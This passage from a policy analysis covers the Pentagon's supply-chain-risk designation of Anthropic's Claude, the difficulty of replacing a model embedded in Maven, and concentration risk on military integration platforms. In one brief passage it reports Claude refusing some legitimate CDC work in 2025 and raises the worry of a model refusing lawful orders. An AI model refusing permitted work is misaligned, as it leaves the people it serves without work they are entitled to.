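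The full court does not appear to have answered by early December 2026. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it under the 2018 law, although its designation under section 3252 is unlawful. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has ended its contracts with Anthropic. Clearinghouse reports that it cancelled them, but government lawyers argued in the California case that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended.

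### Does the power fit the dispute?

In 2010, Congress passed what became section 3252 because it was concerned that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The "supply-chain risk" label is still more typically applied to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

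There is a reasonable argument for using such a power against a friendly supplier. A maker's good intentions don't help soldiers if its model refuses a lawful order in combat. Claude had already refused some legitimate work in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. Nobody suggested malice, but the agency still couldn't use the tool for some of the work it was meant to do.

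The Pentagon also argued that ordinary purchasing powers could not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, because ending its own agreement with the company would not remove Claude from a product that Palantir supplied. Lin replied that the memo had never raised this concern and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. The Pentagon could presumably also have used its contract with Palantir to require that the company supply only models with an "any lawful use" term.

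The main difference between a usage limit and sabotage is that the buyer can read the limit before signing. The Pentagon knew about both of Anthropic's restrictions and could have refused to buy on those terms. A buyer has no such choice about a hidden fault, which is a good reason to let the secretary act quickly against a suspected saboteur, but a weaker reason to do so against a supplier whose terms are in the contract.

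The designation also covered far more than the disputed uses. A depot that used Claude to summarise repair manuals would lose it too, though neither limit affected that work. And a supplier that sees a competitor punished after warning about its model's limitations may withhold similar warnings that authorizing officials need.

An ordinary purchasing decision would have been a better response to an open disagreement about terms, even if the D.C. Circuit is right that the 2018 law allows more. This does not settle who was right about the terms. The Pentagon had a reasonable case for not depending on a supplier that restricts lawful uses, and Lin agreed that it could choose another supplier.

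### Replacing an embedded model

Agencies that offered Claude as a separate service dropped it quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the next week. The Pentagon had six months to remove them. The war in Iran began the day after the order, and CSIS cites press reports that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven in that war.

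The six months could mean either that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage or that it did but could not quickly replace a component it depended on. Michael's explanation at least partly supports the second reading. CSIS quotes him as saying that the Pentagon was "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models in classified systems.

Palantir says its software works with many models. That may be true and still not help much, because a modular connection is useful only if another model is already running on the same classified network. Suppose the planning tool's assistant used Claude on such a network. Its maker would have to do roughly the following:

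1. Find every use of Claude, including in parts bought from other companies.
2. Choose a replacement that the network's officials already allow.
3. Rewrite the assistant's instructions, since wording that worked well with one model may work badly with another.
4. Repeat the tests, including attacks through hostile documents, and give the results to the authorizing official.
5. Run both models side by side for a while, then switch over and delete the old one.

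The first step can be hard. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Anthropic's help. For example, it was unclear whether the company had to rewrite the planning tool's search box if a programmer had used Claude to write it.

Testing may take the longest. Suppose 40 applications on a platform use the same model and the available testers can check two a week. Testing all 40 would take 20 weeks, or 140 of the 180 days, leaving 40 days for everything else. An operator could shorten this by testing the new model once for all 40, but each application gives the model different documents and lets it take different actions, so some separate testing would still be needed.

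The Pentagon does not seem to have finished removing Claude within the 180 days. On 25 September, more than three weeks after the deadline, Huamani reported that the appeals ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude. The California injunction may have slowed the work, so the delay may not be due to technical difficulty alone. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, according to CSIS, but the Pentagon has not said publicly which of them, if any, has replaced Claude in Maven.

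Hosting gave the Pentagon some protection because Anthropic could not reach the deployed model, so Claude would have kept running even if the company had wanted to stop it. An application that calls a model on the provider's own servers lacks this protection. If that provider withdrew, the planning tool's assistant could stop working the same day. Its users would then need transition help, a term that the Pentagon's instruction recommends but does not require.

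## Concentration risk at the integration layer

Claude was only one component of Maven, yet the Pentagon apparently could not remove it in six months. The integration layer would be much harder to replace, because the hosted applications get their data and their users' identities through it. If the layer fails, the planning, logistics and fire-control applications can all stop at once, even if none of them has a fault.

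Concentration risk is the risk that one failure, compromise or commercial dispute disables many functions that depend on the same provider or component. The risk grows with the number of functions a force would lose at once and how badly the force needs them.

Concentration risk differs from vendor lock-in, which is the cost and delay of leaving a supplier. An army is locked in if its payroll program would take three years to replace, but it loses only payroll if that program fails. An army that runs all its applications on one platform loses them all when the platform fails, even if it has almost no lock-in and could move them within a week.

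A supplier's market dominance, meaning a large share of sales, doesn't measure how much a platform depends on it. A five-person firm with hardly any sales might have written the log-in component that every application on the platform needs. A company could also sell most of the world's command software without endangering an army that doesn't use it.

A single point of failure is a part with no backup whose failure stops a system. It may affect only one function, as with a radio mast that serves one outpost. Concentration risk can exist even without a single point of failure. For example, two log-in servers can back each other up, but if both run the same faulty software, they can crash together and lock everyone out of 40 applications.

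### Four routes to a shared failure

Applications most obviously fail together when they share identity and data services. If the digital certificate of the platform's log-in service expires, all 40 applications keep running but nobody can open them. Amazon's commercial cloud had a similar failure in October 2025, when a fault in the software that manages network addresses made one database service unreachable and other Amazon services that relied on it failed too. An attacker who could forge the platform's log-in tokens could do more damage, because they could enter any application as any user. Isolating the applications from each other would not help, since each one would accept the forged token.

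Shared software updates can spread a fault faster than people can stop it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A platform operator who updates every server on the same night runs the same risk, and some of NGC2's servers are in vehicles far from a technician.

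Inherited approvals can lapse together even when no software has failed. If the planning tool and 39 other applications rely on the platform's logging, and an assessor finds that the logs have been incomplete for a year, all 40 security packages contain the same false statement. If the authorizing official then withdraws the platform's authorization, the applications have no authorized place to run. The official would probably allow a short extension with conditions, especially in wartime. There seems to be no public case of all the applications on a platform losing approval this way.

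The platform vendor may also compete with the companies it hosts. According to CSIS, Palantir lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's baseline capabilities, so a company that brings a planning tool to Maven competes with Palantir. Palantir could tell its own planning team about an interface change six months before it tells the outside company, or repair its own connection first. If outside vendors leave Maven, more functions will depend on Palantir, and a contract dispute with Palantir would affect all of them. There is no public evidence that Palantir has favored its own tools over a Maven vendor's in this way, and Open DAGIR's rule against tying layers together was meant to reduce the incentive to do so.

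Palantir contests systems that the government builds for itself. Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026) reports the company's complaint that the Defense Intelligence Agency was spending heavily on MARS, an intelligence system built from scratch with unreliable results. The agency replied that MARS is mostly commercial software in a modular, open design.

### Forty applications on one platform or four

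A calculation with invented numbers shows what a force gains and loses by spreading its applications across several platforms. Suppose it has 40 applications, and each platform has a 2 percent chance per year of a total compromise, in which an attacker takes over everything on it. The force can put all 40 on one platform, or ten on each of four platforms that fail independently.

The expected loss is 0.8 applications a year in both cases, since 40 × 0.02 and 4 × 10 × 0.02 both equal 0.8. The chance of losing all 40 is 2 percent with the single platform and 0.02^4, or 0.000016 percent, with four. But the chance of losing at least one platform is almost four times as high with four platforms, at 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8 percent, compared with 2 percent for the single platform.

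Supporters of consolidation would argue that one platform is easier to defend. If that reduces the single platform's risk to 1 percent, its expected loss falls to 0.4 applications, half that of the four platforms, and incidents become even rarer. The chance of losing all 40 applications also halves, but it is still 62,500 times as high as on four independent platforms.

That enormous ratio depends on the assumption that the platforms fail independently. Suppose all four use the same log-in component, and a fault in it would bring them all down. If the component has a 0.5 percent yearly chance of such a fault, and each platform's total risk is still 2 percent, the yearly chance of losing all 40 applications rises to about 0.5 percent.

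| | One platform, 2% risk | One platform, 1% risk | Four independent platforms, 2% each | Four platforms with a shared component, 2% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected applications lost per year | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of losing at least one platform | 2% | 1% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Chance of losing all 40 applications | 2% | 1% | 0.000016% | 0.5% |

If losing 40 applications together does exactly 40 times the harm of losing one, the single platform at 1 percent is the best choice in the table. The four independent platforms become better once a total loss does more than twice that harm. With the shared component, a total loss has to do more than three times that harm before the four platforms are better.

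In combat it could easily be that bad, because applications back one another up. An officer who loses the planning tool can still look up a battalion's fuel in the logistics application, but not if both are down. For routine office work, the better-defended single platform is probably the right choice.

Some existing military AI platforms share components. Maven runs on Palantir's platform, and NGC2's data layer includes Palantir's Foundry. A serious flaw in Palantir's code might therefore affect both, although separate networks and installations would slow an attacker down.

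### How much depends on a few layers

Defense One reports that every US combatant command now uses Maven and that, by Cameron Stanley's count, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. In 2024, Palantir executives expected the work to cover five commands at first (DefenseScoop, 2026). If the Pentagon has switched off the replaced systems, nobody can go back to them when Maven fails.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), Feinberg wrote that the change would provide "stable funding and resourcing". The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the change took effect, and Harper still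 described it as an instruction eight days before the deadline.

The Marine Corps settled on its own Maven licence in August 2025. The licence gives all Marines access, from tactical units to supporting bases (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025).

Allies have bought the same product. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that NATO bought its version in six months without competition. A representative of NATO's military headquarters said Maven was already active in nine member nations. Poland signed for five years of access on 27 November 2026, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (2026).

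Britain announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 on AI for military decisions and targeting. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* says the partnership identified opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years, while heise online's *Palantir* describes an agreement of up to £1.5 billion. The larger figure seems to be Palantir's promised investment in Britain rather than a British spending commitment.

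In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of NGC2's data layer, which combines Lattice and Foundry with registries and data transformation tools from Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Having three suppliers does not provide redundancy, because they do different jobs and cannot replace one another. If users need all three parts, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 3 percent.

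Anduril's part in NGC2 falls under a wider contract that the Army signed in March, which also covers hardware and drone defence. U.S. Army (2026) puts the contract's maximum value at $20 billion and explains that the Army has not committed this money. In Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026), Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said of the contract, "There's no money attached to it".

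Many of the large sums in news reports are ceilings of this kind, not spending. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026) describes the Pentagon's budget request for wider access to Maven, and that request is not spending either.

| Agreement or request | Published sum | What the sum is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir's main Maven contract | Nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, up from $480 million | Ceiling | DefenseScoop |
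| Wider access to Maven, fiscal 2027 | More than $1.5 billion | Request to Congress | DefenseScoop |
| Marine Corps licence | None given | | U.S. Marine Corps |
| NATO's Maven | None given | | Rozouvan |
| Poland's Maven | About $300 million over five years | Contract value | *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* |
| British partnership with Palantir | Up to £750 million over five years | Possible future work | *Project Maven* |
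| Army agreement with Palantir | Up to $10 billion | Ceiling | Breaking Defense |
| Army contract with Anduril | Up to $20 billion over ten years | Ceiling; the first order was for $87 million | Breaking Defense |

The one-year request for Maven exceeds the contract's total ceiling through 2029. If Congress grants the request, the Pentagon will presumably need a higher ceiling or another contract.

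Figures for money the Pentagon has actually committed are scarcer and much smaller. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that Palantir won $27 million in fiscal 2025 through one simplified method of buying commercial technology, which was 40 percent of the unclassified money committed that way. The total was only about $68 million. The number of functions that depend on a layer is a better guide to concentration risk than any of these sums.

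### Outages, audits and attempts to switch

There appears to be no public record of a Maven outage. Short failures have probably happened on a platform with over 100,000 users, but the Pentagon would have good reason not to publicise them during a war. Outsiders therefore can't judge Maven's reliability from the public record.

One military outage that became public involved a shared satellite network. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) describes a Navy test of drone boats off California in August 2025. During the test, SpaceX's Starlink failed worldwide, about two dozen boats lost communications, and operations stopped for almost an hour. Because all the boats relied on Starlink, adding more boats would not have prevented the stoppage.

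The best public evidence on switching providers comes from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships. Its cloud environment is not an AI platform, but like one, it supplies shared services to many programs, including weapons testing and wargaming. It relies on Microsoft's own tools for containers, databases, encryption keys and monitoring. In 2025 NAVSEA decided to stay with Microsoft without a competition. NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* estimates that moving to another provider would take at least 36 months and affect all 15 organisations that use the environment.

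Much of that delay comes from approval. The environment inherits security controls from Microsoft's cloud, and the command wrote that nobody could duplicate them "without significant delay and cost". Officials would have to accredit the rebuilt environment again. A customer leaving a platform can therefore be delayed for months because it loses the inherited controls that saved its vendor months when joining.

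NAVSEA had a reason to make switching sound difficult, because it was justifying its decision to skip a competition. But Amazon, Google and Oracle told the command that they could not support everything it needed in its current form or in the time available. G2 Ops, the small company that held the previous contract, protested to GAO, which rejected its arguments, including one that the market research was flawed. The ruling lends the Navy's account some support, although it was not an audit of the 36-month estimate.

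Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026) reports that the command had cloud orders with both Amazon ($76 million) and Microsoft ($65 million). Amazon could not take over Microsoft's share of the work, so having two suppliers did not give the command a fallback.

An audit might show how common this is. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced the *Audit of the DoD’s Sole Source Awards for Cloud Computing*, which Congress had asked for. The results do not seem to be public yet.

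The Army is trying a much faster switch in the 25th Infantry Division, which had been testing a version of NGC2 led by Lockheed Martin while the 4th tested Anduril's. Since June, Anduril has been installing its data layer in the 25th as well, and Zach Kramer, who leads the work there, hoped to finish by the end of 2026, "if not sooner", according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*.

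Even if the change takes the full six months, it will take a sixth of the time the Navy estimated. The 25th's system was a prototype less than a year old, so fewer applications and habits depended on it, and Lockheed has stayed to help with the change. Judging by this comparison, a force that is going to switch should do so early. But the Army has given up its most realistic second platform, a rival data layer that a division was already using.

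### The argument against consolidation

The case that consolidation endangers resilience and competition runs roughly like this:

1. A growing share of a force's work depends on one integration layer.
2. An accident, an attack or a dispute can put the whole layer out of use.
3. The force could not replace the layer in time to matter.
4. Rivals have less and less reason to build an alternative, so the dependence lasts.

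Growing dependence on Maven for targeting and operations is hard to dispute, given how many commands use it and how many older systems it has absorbed. Growing dependence on a single platform is less clear for office work, because GenAI.mil offers chatbots from three companies. A dispute with one company would leave the other two, but all three chatbots would become unavailable if the portal's login failed.

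Defenders of consolidation mostly dispute how likely a total loss is. One well-funded platform can afford better security staff than four poorly funded ones, and a single monitoring team can notice the same stolen account in three applications. According to Bloomberg (2026), Feinberg made a similar case in the March memo, writing that program-of-record status would bring rigorous testing and clear accountability. Despite these advantages, a platform that holds everything also attracts more determined attackers, and an attack its monitoring tools miss can go unnoticed in every application. In the example of 40 applications, even halving the risk left a 1 percent chance of losing everything in any year.

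Government ownership of data does not make applications portable, though officials often cite it in response to worries about replacement. Recovery would be hopeless without the data, but the Navy presumably owned the data in its Microsoft environment and still expected to need three years. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, object that Palantir owns the Maven platform even though taxpayers paid for its development.

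The competition argument is the most mixed. A shared platform makes entry easier for a small company, which can adapt its planning tool once, inherit most of its security controls from the platform and reach thousands of users. The Army plans to keep adding and dropping NGC2 vendors, and according to the U.S. Army, Joseph Welch promised that companies that integrate and keep delivering value would "do well". In March, the Army also promised that Anduril's enterprise contract would not replace competition on future programs.

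Competition among applications is different from competition for the layer beneath them, because each new application makes that layer more useful and harder to displace. The Army compared two data layers for months before choosing one, which is good evidence that consolidation followed a contest. Another contest may not be possible in five years, because a challenger would have to match a layer that dozens of applications already use.

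The Pentagon has not always tried to hold a competition. In August 2026, Feinberg told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir services through March 2027, to help find delays in munitions production. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that his memo did not mention the justifications that the rules require for buying without competition. An anonymous official told DefenseScoop that the department routinely issues such memos involving many companies, but declined to name another example.

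On balance, the argument about resilience is stronger than the one about competition, because one total failure would be enough to justify it and the force would have little time to respond. A force should therefore spend some of what it saves through consolidation on preparing for a total loss. The argument is not a reason to break up the Pentagon's platforms, because a force with four weak platforms would have more incidents and less shared data.

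### Remedies by cost and effect

Some precautions are inexpensive because each addresses only one kind of failure. The operator can send each update to a few servers and wait a day before sending it to the rest. It can also keep a small emergency log-in service that runs on different software. The authorizing official can decide in advance what happens to hosted applications if the platform's authorization lapses, for instance by letting them run for 30 days with outside connections closed. The contract can require the platform vendor to tell outside companies about interface changes at the same time as its own developers. These precautions would not help much against an attacker who already controls the integration layer.

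A tested fallback is a simpler way to do the most urgent work without the platform. For example, the platform could export unit positions, fuel levels and current orders every hour, in a common format, to a few laptops with their own accounts. A brigade could use the laptops to keep moving for a day or two, though not to plan a campaign. If the platform has a 2 percent chance of total loss in a year, and the fallback works four times in five, the chance of losing those basic functions falls to 0.4 percent. That is a larger improvement than halving the platform's own risk. The fallback requires some equipment, a few staff and time in exercises.

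The fallback has to be independent of the platform. If the laptops check passwords with the platform's log-in service, they will fail along with it. If an attacker corrupts the fuel figures, any later exports will be corrupted too, so the staff should keep older copies. The simplest realistic test is to switch the platform off for four hours during an exercise, without warning the staff, and see which jobs stop. Commanders may dislike this because it spoils an expensive day of training, but otherwise they would discover the same problems during a war.

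Portability drills address the slower problem of replacing a platform. Once a year, engineers move one application to another company's platform and record how long the move takes and what breaks. An assessor should take part, since getting new approvals can take as long as writing new code. Moving the planning tool might occupy a few engineers for several weeks. Engineers would essentially have to rewrite an application built entirely with Palantir's toolkit, which is useful to know before signing a five-year renewal.

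Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) reports that NAVSEA plans to reduce its dependence on Microsoft by moving towards open container standards. A drill would show whether this works, because a container that still calls Microsoft's database and key services cannot run without Microsoft. Drills would not help soldiers during an actual platform failure.

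A full second platform gives more protection than any of these measures but costs far more. Poland is paying about $60 million a year for Maven, and a second platform would cost a similar force roughly that much again, plus the cost of duplicate connections, approvals and training. The second platform also has to be kept running with current data, because one that takes three weeks to start is of little use in a battle. For most forces, a second platform makes sense only for a few functions, such as directing artillery and tracking friendly units.

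Toh and Mullins would go further and rebuild the government's own ability to develop and maintain key AI infrastructure, especially its data systems. They accept that this would be inefficient and have upfront costs. A modest version of this seems worthwhile even for a force that keeps buying commercial platforms, because fallbacks and drills need engineers who understand the integration layer and don't work for its vendor.

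The United States government could restrict both Maven and any American rival, which gives European governments another reason to want a second platform. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve et al., 2026) reports that defence ministries are looking for ways to rely less on American technology. The Dutch defence minister has promised to replace Palantir with European suppliers where possible, according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026).

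Speed is the main argument against waiting for a European product. *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*, in The European Conservative, reports that Adm. Pierre Vandier, a French senior NATO commander, said Palantir had "no real competitor" able to deliver as quickly as NATO needed. He added that anyone who wants an alternative must prove it can deliver a working system fast.

France is testing a platform called Arcadia, which it presents as an alternative that can exchange data with Maven. Germany is wary of Arcadia because its technology comes entirely from French companies, according to internal notes that Politico obtained and The Next Web summarised in *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. Berlin is developing its own platform, but according to the notes it will have to work alongside the French one. If each country's platform could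 read the other's data and run a few of its essential applications, each country would have a partial fallback for little more than the price of the platform it already wanted.
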